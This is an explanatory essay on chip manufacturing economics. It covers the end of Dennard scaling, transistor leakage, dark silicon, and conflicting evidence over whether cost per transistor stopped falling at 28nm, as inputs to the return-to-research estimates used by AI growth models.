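# The End of Dennard Scaling and the Stall in Cost per Transistor as Evidence on Returns to Chip Research

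## How chips improve and why forecasters care

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits, whose basic part is the transistor, an electrical switch. For decades, chips improved mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. In the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors stopped holding down the power chips consume, which engineers call the end of Dennard scaling. From about 2012, by several accounts, shrinking also stopped making each transistor cheaper, while the cost of designing a chip kept rising.

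Models that forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) from investment need an estimate of how much better and cheaper chips become with each extra unit of research, because AI runs on chips and chips are expensive. People often cite these slowdowns as proof that this return is low and falling. Whether they are right depends partly on what "better" means for a chip, which is easier to understand with some knowledge of how companies make one.

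### From design to finished chip

A transistor either passes current or blocks it. Enough of them wired together can do arithmetic and store data. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors, according to TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*. Nvidia's AI chip Rubin has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

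Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also makes the AI chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware.

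Making a chip begins with design, in which engineers decide what the chip must do, work out its logic, and use software to turn the logic into a physical layout. They also simulate the circuit and check it for errors before manufacturing. Grunewald and Phenicie report in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. Design firms such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees. The foundry gives the designers a kit of rules for one manufacturing process, so a design fits that process and perhaps its close variants. Moving a design to a very different process means redoing much of the work.

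Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, now usually 300mm across. The foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, much like a stencil. It then washes away part of the coating, etches the material underneath, and fires charged atoms into chosen spots to change how well those spots conduct electricity. Hundreds of such steps build first the transistors and then the layers of metal wiring that connect them. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips. A wafer yields anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of chips, depending on their size (Li 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*).

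The machines treat the whole wafer together, which explains most of the economics of chipmaking. A single pass through the factory produces trillions of transistors. If the foundry can fit twice as many transistors on a wafer and the wafer costs no more to process, each transistor costs half as much. The saving shrinks if the finer process needs more steps or more expensive machines, or if more of the chips are defective.

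### What a node is

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a node. Traditionally, each new node made the smallest features about 30% shorter. This roughly halved the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit in the same space.

Nodes are named after lengths, such as 28nm or 5nm, where a nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre. According to Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), through the 1970s and 1980s the number matched both the length of the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current, and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. The two dimensions diverged in the mid-1990s. Transistors of the 130nm node had 70nm gates, and when Intel reached 22nm in 2011 its gates were 26nm long. The number is now a label, and taken literally, a move from 5nm to 3nm would fit almost 2.8 times as many transistors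 in the same area. TSMC advertises about 1.6 times the logic density for N3E, one of its 3nm processes, over its 5nm process.

### Moore's law and four separate trends

The best-known statement about chip progress is Gordon Moore's projection of how many components a chip would carry. Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, made it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), where he considered what number would make each component cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but beyond some number, defects ruin too many chips. The cheapest number in 1965 was about 50. Moore observed that it had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost of each component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level within five years.

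In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is the version of Moore's law most people now know. The industry came to treat the forecast as a target, and the Computer History Museum's *1965* calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The forecast held up well, as transistor counts rose from 2,300 on the 4004 to 54 billion on Nvidia's A100. That is between 24 and 25 doublings in about five decades, or one every two years. But it has become less clear what counts as one chip. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) describes how Rubin's 336 billion transistors sit on two large pieces of silicon that Nvidia joins together.

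In everyday use "Moore's law" has come to cover nearly any improvement in computers. That habit did little harm while everything improved together, but it blurs four quantities that can move separately:

- **Transistors per chip**, the count that Moore's law describes.
- **Speed**, which engineers often measure by the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes each second.
- **Power per operation**, the electricity a chip uses for each calculation.
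- **Cost per transistor**, the manufacturing cost of a wafer's working chips divided by the number of transistors on them. It leaves out the cost of designing the chip and the seller's profit.

For a long time, shrinking transistors improved all four. Moore noted in his 1965 article that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit of area. Individual processors became about 10,000 times faster during the 1980s and 1990s without much increase in cost or power, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

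Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains the fall in cost with simple arithmetic. Cost per transistor equals the cost of processing a given area of silicon multiplied by the area each transistor occupies. If the processing cost stays flat and a new node halves the area every three years, as happened until the mid-1990s, cost per transistor falls by about 21% a year. For the later period, when new nodes arrived every two years, the same calculation gives a fall of almost 30% a year. Both rates depend on the processing cost per area staying nearly flat. Each new node made a wafer more expensive to process, but the industry offset this by occasionally moving to larger wafers, most recently to 300mm in about 2002.

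Clock rates and transistor counts stopped growing together around 2004. Using clock rate as its measure, the National Research Council estimated that processor performance grew about a hundredfold per decade before 2004 and only about twofold per decade afterwards, a figure that includes its forecast to 2020. The number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially, so someone who tracked only that number would have missed the slowdown.

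Foundries such as TSMC now give separate figures for speed, power and density. TSMC's 7nm process offered up to 30% more speed than its 16nm process, a 55% power saving and three times the logic density. For N2P, a recent 2nm process, the company claims about 18% more performance than N3E, 36% less power and only around 20% more transistors in the same area. The two jumps differ in length, and the density measures may not match exactly, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a buyer who cares about electricity would rate N2P quite differently from one who cares about transistor count. Neither description gives the cost per transistor.

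### Computation per dollar

AI developers want transistors for the arithmetic they perform, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Chipmakers quote speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations a second, when it works with 4-bit numbers. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers like these.

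Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price, usually measured in FLOP per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. It can rise even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, about six times as much, yet Epoch AI finds that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That is a doubling about every year and a half, faster than the longer trend. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, Epoch AI finds a doubling roughly every 2.5 years, which would be a little over fivefold in six years.

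Price-performance depends only partly on cost per transistor. The price of an AI chip also covers its memory, its design and the seller's profit, so a larger profit margin can lower price-performance even if transistors get cheaper. The number of operations a chip performs depends on how its designers use the transistors as well as on how many there are, so a better arrangement of the same transistors can raise price-performance even if the cost of each one stays the same.

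Computation per dollar matters to AI developers because computation is their largest expense. In Epoch AI's January 2026 analysis, chips and the time to run them made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies with available breakdowns. Cheaper computation lets a developer train a larger model or serve more users on the same budget.

Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, 33% from longer training runs and 27% from higher performance per chip. But training runs cannot keep getting longer, and spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy, indefinitely, so longer-range forecasts depend more on how fast chips improve.

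### What an AI growth model does with chip research

The easiest way to forecast price-performance is to extend the past trend. Bio Anchors, an early and influential framework for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, did this with a doubling time of 2.5 years. This method doesn't account for how much research produced the trend, so the forecast stays the same even if companies triple their spending on chip research or AI begins to do some of that research.

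An AI growth model tries to supply the missing connection. It is an economic model in which investment, research and automation feed back on one another. One example is the Full Takeoff Model, from a report by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. At its centre is a multiplication:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

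"Effective compute" here means the computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for software quality. Effective compute rises eightfold if better algorithms double what each FLOP achieves, chip research doubles the FLOP per dollar, and the developer doubles the budget.

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on chip research raises FLOP per dollar. This increases effective compute, which allows AI to take over more tasks. Some of those tasks are part of chip research, so research may speed up and FLOP per dollar may rise faster. But the model assigns a share of research tasks to machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace, so a shortage of laboratories and tools can slow research even when the AI workforce is very large.

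*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, adds a longer path through the whole economy, in which AI automates work, output grows, and people reinvest part of it in chips, factories and research. Users can set the returns to research and an upper limit on hardware efficiency.

A weaker form of the loop existed before modern AI. Flamm points out that cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and engineer the next generation of chips.

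How strongly the loop runs through hardware depends a great deal on the return to hardware research, or r. This is the number of times a chosen measure of chip progress doubles when the total research ever done on chips doubles. If the measure is computation per dollar and r is 5, doubling that total brings five doublings, or 32 times the computation per dollar. If r is 1, it brings only twice the computation per dollar. Open Philanthropy's model uses a value of about 5.

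The value of r depends on the measure chosen. Chip research continued after 2004 but clock rates barely changed, so r for clock rate would be close to zero over those years, while r for transistors per chip would not. The slowdowns concern power and cost per transistor, but growth models require an r for computation per dollar.

*AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the industry's spending on equipment and talent as growing at an unsustainable rate while transistor density took longer and longer to double. We would expect this pattern if r were low and falling, but it might also appear if one line of improvement had become hard and researchers were starting to find gains elsewhere.

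## Dennard scaling and why it ended

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which has to escape through the chip's surface. If a manufacturer fits twice as many transistors into the same area and each uses as much power as before, that area gives off twice the heat. For about thirty years, smaller transistors also needed less power, which kept the heat manageable. The rule that explains this drop in power is called Dennard scaling.

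### The 1974 rules

The rule comes from IBM, where Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to shrink the type of transistor used in nearly all chips today (*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, 1974). In this transistor, current flows through a silicon channel. A gate sits above the channel on a thin insulating layer, and the gate's voltage determines whether the channel conducts.

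Dennard scaling divides every dimension of a transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor k. It also multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same throughout the transistor, so the smaller transistor behaves like a scale model of the larger one. Dennard's team built transistors with k = 5 and found that their current and voltage curves, after rescaling by five, closely matched those of the larger ones.

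The table shows the consequences as a general rule and then for one node. The National Research Council gives 1.4 as the typical k, which matches the usual 30% cut in length from one node to the next. In the last column, everything shrinks except the voltage.

| Quantity | Rule | One node (k = 1.4) | One node, voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width and thickness | 1/k | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.7 | 1 |
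| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The power figures follow from a formula for the power that a transistor uses as it switches on and off:

switching power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge needed to raise a part's voltage by one volt, and smaller parts have less of it. Frequency is how often the transistor switches. Moving one node under Dennard's rules multiplies capacitance by 0.7, voltage squared by 0.5 and frequency by 1.4, so each transistor uses about half as much power. The same area holds twice as many transistors, so it uses the same power as before while running 1.4 times as fast.

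If the voltage stays fixed, capacitance still falls to 0.7 and frequency still rises to 1.4, but these cancel, so each transistor uses as much power as its predecessor. Twice as many transistors in the same area therefore use twice the power. Dennard returned to this case three decades later in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), which projected a fourfold rise in power per area over two nodes at constant voltage.

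Manufacturers never followed Dennard's rules exactly. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012), in *CPU DB*, collected data on 790 processors and found that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until roughly the 600nm generation, because other components ran on 5 volts. It then dropped to 3.3 volts and fell roughly with the square root of feature size until the 130nm node, more slowly than the rules required. Power per area rose more than 32-fold from 1985, when Intel released its 386 processor, to 2005.

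Voltage was only part of the reason, because designers also raised clock rates much faster than transistors sped up, largely by splitting the processor's work into more and shorter steps. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, put the increase at about twofold per generation, compared with 1.4-fold under Dennard's rules. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that if clock rates had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, the processors of 2012 would have run at around 500 megahertz (MHz), several times slower than they did.

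Some of the clock-rate growth of the 1990s came from letting processors use more power. Their power consumption rose from a few watts to about 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling, so that increase could happen only once. Comparing clock rates before and after 2004 therefore overstates how much the improvement of transistors slowed.

### Why voltage stopped falling

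Manufacturers stopped cutting voltage because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is switched off.

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate reaches a level called the threshold voltage. Below that level, an energy barrier blocks most electrons, but heat always gives a few enough energy to cross it. At room temperature, each 60 millivolt (mV) drop in gate voltage below the threshold reduces the current at most tenfold. This limit depends only on the temperature and the charge of an electron, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it. Real transistors need a somewhat larger drop for the same tenfold reduction, about 80 mV for the design in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (Taur, 2002).

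Lowering the threshold voltage by 100 mV puts a switched-off transistor 100 mV closer to being on. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage rises tenfold for every 60 mV, so it rises by a factor of 10^(100/60), or about 46. If a tenfold rise takes 80 mV, the factor is about 18. Taur used a factor of about ten for a processor running at 100°C, because leakage is less sensitive to the threshold at higher temperatures, though a hot transistor also leaks more to begin with.

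He argued that a chip with 100 million transistors could tolerate an average leakage of a few times 10⁻⁸ amperes per switched-off transistor. If each transistor leaks 3 × 10⁻⁸ amperes and, for simplicity, all of them are off, the chip leaks 3 amperes, which wastes 3 watts at 1 volt. Lowering the threshold voltage by 100 mV raises the waste to 30 watts. Lowering it by another 100 mV raises the waste to 300 watts, more than twice what air cooling can remove, before the chip does any computing.

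Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage slows the chip, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. The slowdown grows sharper as the two get close. Taur concluded that for fast chips the threshold could not go much below 0.2 volts or the supply much below 1 volt.

Horowitz and colleagues treated the choice of threshold voltage as an optimisation problem. For a simple circuit at the 90nm node, the threshold that used the least energy for the speed was 182 mV with a 1-volt supply and 321 mV with a 0.55-volt supply. The best threshold rises as the supply voltage falls, and the circuit gets much slower. At the best settings, leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Chipmakers had therefore accepted the higher leakage of the early 2000s on purpose, because chips with less leakage would have needed more total power to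 run at the same speed.

Designers could still use low voltage if they could accept a slower chip. *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies* (2001), also from IBM, similarly argued that shrinking has different end points for memory, portable devices and fast processors.

Current also leaks through the gate's insulator. Dennard's rules require this layer to get thinner along with everything else, and Thompson, Packan and Bohr (1998), in *MOS Scaling*, found that over two decades of Intel's technologies the channel had stayed about 45 times as long as the insulator was thick. By around 2000 the insulator was only a few layers of atoms thick, thin enough for electrons to cross by quantum tunnelling. The tunnelling current grows exponentially as the layer thins, and reducing the voltage helps very little. Thompson and colleagues put the minimum thickness for silicon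 dioxide, the standard insulator, at about 1.6nm, and Taur put it at 1.0 to 1.5nm.

### Flat clocks, more cores and dark silicon

The consequences reached the market in May 2004, when Intel cancelled two processors, code-named Tejas and Jayhawk, and acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to a New York Times report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, described the change of plan as a hard right-hand turn. "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," he said in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* (2004).

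In October Intel also dropped its planned 4 gigahertz (GHz) Pentium 4 and kept 3.8 GHz as its top speed (The Register, *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*, 2004). Its first PC processor ran at 5 MHz in 1979, so clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold in 25 years (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, 2004). In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, about 1.6 times the 2004 speed.

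The supply voltage levelled off at about the same time. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that fast chips at the 90nm node ran on 1 to 1.2 volts, and that lowering both the supply and threshold voltages at the next node would increase total power for a given speed.

*Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a set of course notes from Gustavus Adolphus College, attributes the plateau in clock speed to smaller gains in energy efficiency. Each generation once gave about 2.8 times as many switching events per unit of energy, enough for twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often. Later the gain was only about twofold. Doubling the number of transistors used all of it, so clock speed had to stay the same.

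Intel's alternative was to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Running a core faster requires a higher voltage, and Dennard and colleagues found in one experiment that energy per operation rose with voltage to the power of 2.5, so the last bit of speed takes by far the most energy. Two cores that each run at half speed can do the same work as one fast core with less energy, provided the task divides neatly between them. Dennard and colleagues projected that a modest cut in voltage between the 65nm and 32nm nodes would allow four times as many cores, each about 32% faster, for the same total power. This projection assumed that manufacturers could make transistors with nearly identical threshold voltages, which was already difficult. Programmers also had to split up the work, and many programs do not split well.

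Adding cores could not solve the problem for good. The National Research Council expected chips with many cores to reach a limit on total power within a few years. Engineers soon called the result "dark silicon", meaning transistors that a chip has but cannot power all at once. A blog post by the chip company Rambus quotes an estimate that energy efficiency can improve by only 40% per generation for a given chip area. We would expect this if the voltage is fixed, because only the capacitance then improves. At an unchanged clock rate, a chip with twice the transistors and 1.4 times the efficiency can switch about 70% of its transistors on the same power as the previous generation. After two generations, the share falls to half.

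The best-known projection, *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh et al., 2011), estimated that 21% of a fixed-size chip would have to stay off at the 22nm node and more than half at 8nm. It also projected that programs written for many cores would run only 7.9 times faster on average by 2024, compared with 32 times if speed had doubled with each node. The projection covered general-purpose processors, so it is weaker evidence about AI chips. Designers can also use dark areas for memory, which switches less often, or for specialised circuits that run only when a program needs them.

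### A limit that engineers saw coming

None of the physics was new in 2004. Dennard and colleagues had written in 1974 that below the threshold a transistor "does not scale as desired". They considered dividing the operating temperature by k as well to fix this, but rejected the idea because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which would upset the rest of the scaling, and because they wanted designs that work at room temperature. Their main concern was memory, where leakage drains the stored charge. Leakage then added little to a chip's total power, and Mark Bohr of Intel noted in a 2007 retrospective on the paper that its rules had left out leakage's effect on power.

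Well before the limit arrived, IBM researchers Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) warned in *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power* that lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage would substantially increase standby power. Looking ten years ahead, they planned for a supply of 1 volt once channels were shorter than 100nm, which is very close to what happened. They expected power per area to rise fourfold in the fastest chips.

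Forecasts of clock speed were much worse. The industry's shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, covered these kinds of leakage in its 2001 edition. But the 2005 edition still projected that processor clock rates would rise by about 17% a year through 2022. The 2007 edition cut this to about 8%. The roadmap's numbers were partly targets, which excuses some of the error. Even so, the people who knew most about leakage had trouble using that knowledge to forecast performance.

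Researchers also could not tell which obstacles would last. In 1998, Thompson and colleagues published a table of what they called fundamental limits for conventional transistors, including a threshold voltage of 0.25 volts, a gate length of 100nm and a minimum insulator thickness. They expected the industry to reach these limits in 2002 unless it found new materials or structures. By 2006, Dennard and colleagues were describing chips with gates shorter than 100nm, at 50 to 70nm for the 90nm node and 35nm for early 65nm-node chips. Intel got past the insulator limit in 2007, but the threshold voltage stayed close to its limit.

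Researchers had thirty years' notice of the leakage problem and a strong commercial reason to fix it, but they still could not lower the threshold voltage much further in fast chips. It is therefore unlikely that they had merely neglected the problem and would soon catch up. The return to research on this one route to better chips fell to nearly zero.

Dennard scaling ended because of thermodynamics, which makes it weaker evidence for a general decline in returns to research. In growth models, diminishing returns mean that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Here, voltage reduction reached a physical limit while research on gate lengths and insulators continued to produce gains. The end of Dennard scaling lowers r for computation per dollar only to the extent that these other routes produced smaller gains, or required more research, than voltage reduction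 would have.

### What kept improving

Transistors kept shrinking, and the pace picked up just as voltage stalled. Danowitz and colleagues found that new nodes came every two to three years up to 130nm and roughly every two years from 90nm onwards. Processors did not get the full benefit, because the average transistor took up more room relative to the smallest feature after 2005. Transistors also continued to switch faster, and designers chose to use that speed to do more work in each clock cycle, which saved energy.

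Two changes to the transistor did much to keep this going. In 2007 Intel replaced the silicon dioxide insulator with one based on the metal hafnium. A layer of this material can be thicker and still have the same effect on the channel, which makes it much harder for electrons to tunnel through. Thompson and colleagues had called for such a material nine years earlier, when the candidates still had serious problems. Several needed a layer of silicon dioxide underneath, which lost much of the gain. They also needed metal gates, which were not yet suitable for small transistors.

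The other change was to the transistor's shape. Starting with Intel's 22nm node in 2011, chipmakers stood the channel up as a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three of its sides. This gives the gate more control over the channel and brings the slope closer to the ideal 60 mV. Suppose a designer wants a transistor that is off to pass a ten-thousandth of the current it passes at the threshold. With a slope of 80 mV, the threshold has to be at least 320 mV (four times 80), but with a slope of 65 mV it can be 260 mV. The designer can then lower the supply voltage a little without losing speed. This gain is limited because a better shape can't bring the slope below 60 mV.

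Energy efficiency, the amount of computation per unit of energy, also continued to rise, but more slowly. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, estimated that it used to double every 1.57 years, according to the encyclopedia article *Dennard scaling*. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, a chip designer at AMD, put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.7 years. Over a decade, the earlier rate multiplies efficiency by about 80 and the later one by about 13. If cumulative research input grew equally fast in both periods, r for energy efficiency fell by about 40%.

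Forecasters also need to know whether this drop happened once or is still going on. Losing voltage reduction is a one-time setback. Each node at fixed voltage still makes a chip about 1.4 times as efficient, so efficiency doubles every four years if nodes arrive every two, and better design adds further gains. We would expect a slower but steady pace after such a setback, whereas steeply diminishing returns would keep lengthening the doubling time.

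Some evidence suggests that the doubling time for energy efficiency has lengthened further. Danowitz and colleagues found that techniques such as stopping the clock in idle parts of a chip had cut power to about an eighth of what it would otherwise have been, but that this saving had stopped growing by 2012. TSMC's figures also suggest a slowdown. Its 7nm process used about 60% to 65% less power than its 16nm process, which arrived about three years earlier. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 2.0 to 2.3 years. N2P uses 36% less power than N3E, also after about three years, which is a doubling every 4.7 years. These are a manufacturer's headline figures for two pairs of processes, and they exclude any gains from chip design.

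Supercomputers show an even sharper slowdown. The most efficient machine on the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, performed 62.7 billion operations per joule in June 2022 and 73.3 billion in November 2025, a gain of only 17%. But the ranking measures arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, and chipmakers have been devoting more of each chip to arithmetic on the shorter numbers that AI uses. Energy efficiency for that arithmetic has risen much faster, partly because designers have specialised their chips for AI, although physics limits how far it can rise.

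## Did cost per transistor stop falling at 28nm?

Transistors kept getting cheaper for several years after their voltage stopped falling. Around 2012, chip companies began to complain that the cost per transistor had stopped falling too. The usual claim is that it reached its lowest point at the 28nm node, which foundries began producing in volume around 2011, and has been flat or rising since.

The claim is hard to check because foundries keep their costs secret. Most of the evidence is consultants' models, slides without numbers on the axes, and rumours about wafer prices. Still, it is enough to show that the stall probably did not begin at 28nm.

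### How shrinking made transistors cheaper

Flamm's arithmetic for cost per transistor, in its full form, allows for defective chips:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

"Good silicon" is the area taken up by chips that work. If a foundry spends $5,000 on a wafer and a fifth of the chips are defective, each working chip costs as much as if the foundry had spent $6,250 on a wafer with no defects. Defects are common when a node is new and become rarer as the foundry gains experience. A node's cost per transistor therefore falls for some years after its launch, so it is easy to underrate a new node by comparing it with a mature one.

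Cost per transistor used to fall 20% to 30% a year because the area per transistor halved every three years, and later every two, while processing cost per unit of area stayed nearly constant. Flamm cites an estimate that processing cost per unit of area rose 5.5% a year from 1983 to 1998, but that estimate includes defective chips. The share of good chips was growing, so the cost per unit of good area rose more slowly. Even with the full 5.5% increase, halving the area every three years would have cut cost per transistor by 16% a year.

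Long-run prices are consistent with this. Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, compared a 14nm Intel processor with the 4004 of 1971 and reported a 60,000-fold fall in price per transistor. That is an average fall of 22% a year over about 44 years.

A smaller transistor is cheaper only if density grows faster than the cost of processing each square millimetre. If a new node doubles density and raises processing cost per area by 30%, each transistor costs 35% less. If processing cost per area also doubles, each transistor costs the same as before, although the chip may still be faster and use less power.

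### Why each node saved less

Processing costs began to climb faster mainly because foundries had to print some layers with more than one exposure. For years they had used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193nm, but by about the 20nm node a single exposure could no longer draw the finest lines close enough together. Foundries split the pattern for such a layer across two or more masks, then exposed and etched the wafer once for each mask. The fin-shaped transistors that helped control leakage needed extra steps too. Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, wrote that cost per area had been rising for several generations and that the increase had recently accelerated.

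Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5nm, can replace several of these exposures with one. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts the price of one machine at about $200 million and that of a leading-edge factory at $20 billion to $30 billion.

In earlier decades the industry would have offset some of this by moving to a larger wafer. A 450mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300mm one, and many steps take about as long on either. When Intel last changed wafer size, its figures show that cost per transistor fell 68% between the 130nm node on 200mm wafers and the 90nm node on 300mm wafers, compared with 51% and 44% at the next two nodes. In 2005 Intel expected 450mm wafers to arrive with its 22nm node. They didn't, so the industry lacked this offset at almost exactly the time when people began to report a stall. By 2018 Flamm considered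 it highly uncertain that 450mm wafers would ever arrive.

Density also became harder to increase, especially in memory. Processors store the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that sits on the same silicon as the logic and can fill much of a chip. One SRAM cell, which stores a single bit, took up 0.027 square micrometres at TSMC's 7nm node, according to SemiWiki. It shrank to 0.021 at 5nm and stayed that size at 3nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. At 2nm it shrank again, to 0.0175.

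A 5nm chip might be half logic and half memory by area. TSMC advertises 1.6 times the logic density for its N3E process. If the memory stays the same size, the chip redesigned for N3E needs 0.5/1.6 + 0.5, or 81%, of the original area. Its overall density rises by only 23%, so the chip gets cheaper only if the wafer costs less than 23% more.

New nodes also arrived less often. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014, when Intel introduced its 14nm node. Intel's next node was then due no earlier than late 2018. According to SemiWiki, TSMC introduced its 3nm node in late 2022, and TSMC says it began volume production at 2nm in 2025. Even if every new node still halved cost per transistor, the cost would fall by only 16% a year with nodes four years apart, compared with 29% a year with nodes two years apart.

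### The case for a stall

Or-Bach (2014) made the best-known version of the claim in *28 nm*, where he called 28nm "the last node of Moore's Law". He argued that later nodes would fit more transistors on a chip but not make them cheaper, and that in most cases the same chip would cost more. Or-Bach is the chief executive of MonolithIC 3D, which develops ways of stacking layers of transistors, so his company stood to gain if ordinary shrinking was no longer worthwhile, though this doesn't make him wrong.

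Two years later, *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Or-Bach, 2016) offered confirmation. It reproduced a table from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) in which the cost of a logic gate, a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation, rose with each generation of fin-shaped transistors. It also cited a slide on which Samsung, which runs a large foundry business, put the lowest cost per transistor at 28nm.

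Interest revived after Milind Shah of Google spoke at the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), an annual conference on transistor technology. According to Or-Bach, Shah concluded that the roughly 30% drop in cost per transistor at each node had "stalled at 28 nm" and that the cost had stayed flat since. Shah plotted the cost of 100 million gates at each node relative to 28nm, and Tom's Hardware describes the line as flat or even rising.

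Neither Or-Bach nor Tom's Hardware gives a source for Shah's figures. Google is a TSMC customer, so Shah may have worked from actual price quotes. If he instead used a consultant's estimates, his chart would add little to what Or-Bach already had.

Foundries and their customers provide some independent support. Flamm notes that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that cost per transistor had risen at 14nm and would keep rising. Samsung's statement is stronger evidence than the customers' complaints, because customers have an obvious reason to complain about a supplier's prices and a foundry has little reason to tell customers that its newest product is poor value.

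Nvidia and AMD also acted on their complaint. They launched 28nm graphics chips in 2011, skipped the 20nm node, and moved to 14nm and 16nm only in 2016. Skipping a node meant giving up performance, which is what the two companies compete on, so the decision is good evidence that 20nm was poor value. Cost may not have been the only reason, since TSMC's 20nm process still used flat transistors, which did less to control leakage. The decision is also weak evidence about the nodes that followed, which both companies adopted.

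### Intel's figures and the single model

Intel insisted throughout that its transistors were still getting cheaper. In 2015 Holt showed investors an index of the company's costs with the 130nm node set to 1. By the 14nm node, processing cost per area had risen to 2.49, but area per transistor had shrunk to about 0.04, so cost per transistor was 0.11. Between 22nm and 14nm, processing cost per area rose 29%, the largest increase in the series, but cost per transistor still fell 38% because area per transistor more than halved. A year later, Holt argued that fins and repeated patterning, which had made wafers expensive, had also increased density more than usual.

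The trouble is that Intel had given investors a different history in 2012. Flamm digitised both charts and calculated the yearly fall in cost per transistor leading up to each node:

| Node | Intel's 2012 figures | Intel's 2015 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 65nm | 30% | 16% |
| 45nm | 28% | 18% |
| 32nm | 18% | 14% |
| 22nm | 18% | 13% |
| 14nm | – | 19% |

The 2012 figures show a marked slowdown in the decline of cost per transistor after 45nm. The 2015 figures show much smaller earlier declines, so the slowdown nearly disappears and the decline appears to accelerate at 14nm. Between 90nm and 22nm, cost per transistor fell by 89% in the 2012 figures and by 74% in the 2015 figures.

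Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of density. Intel used to divide the number of transistors on a real processor by the chip's area, but later seems to have used the density of small standard circuits packed as tightly as the design rules allow, which ignores the room a real processor needs for wiring. He also found it odd that Intel's area per transistor shrank by the same 38% at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than measurements. Intel's figures are decent evidence that cost per transistor was still falling at 14nm, but poor evidence of how fast it was falling.

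Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said in a 2015 IEDM keynote, summarised in McLellan's *Moore's Law at 50* (2016), that all the charts showing costs rising after 28nm went back to a single report by the consultancy IBS. He added that IBS had used a model because foundries publish so little. If he was right, a dozen such charts provide about as much evidence as one. The table that Or-Bach presented as confirmation in 2016 also came from IBS.

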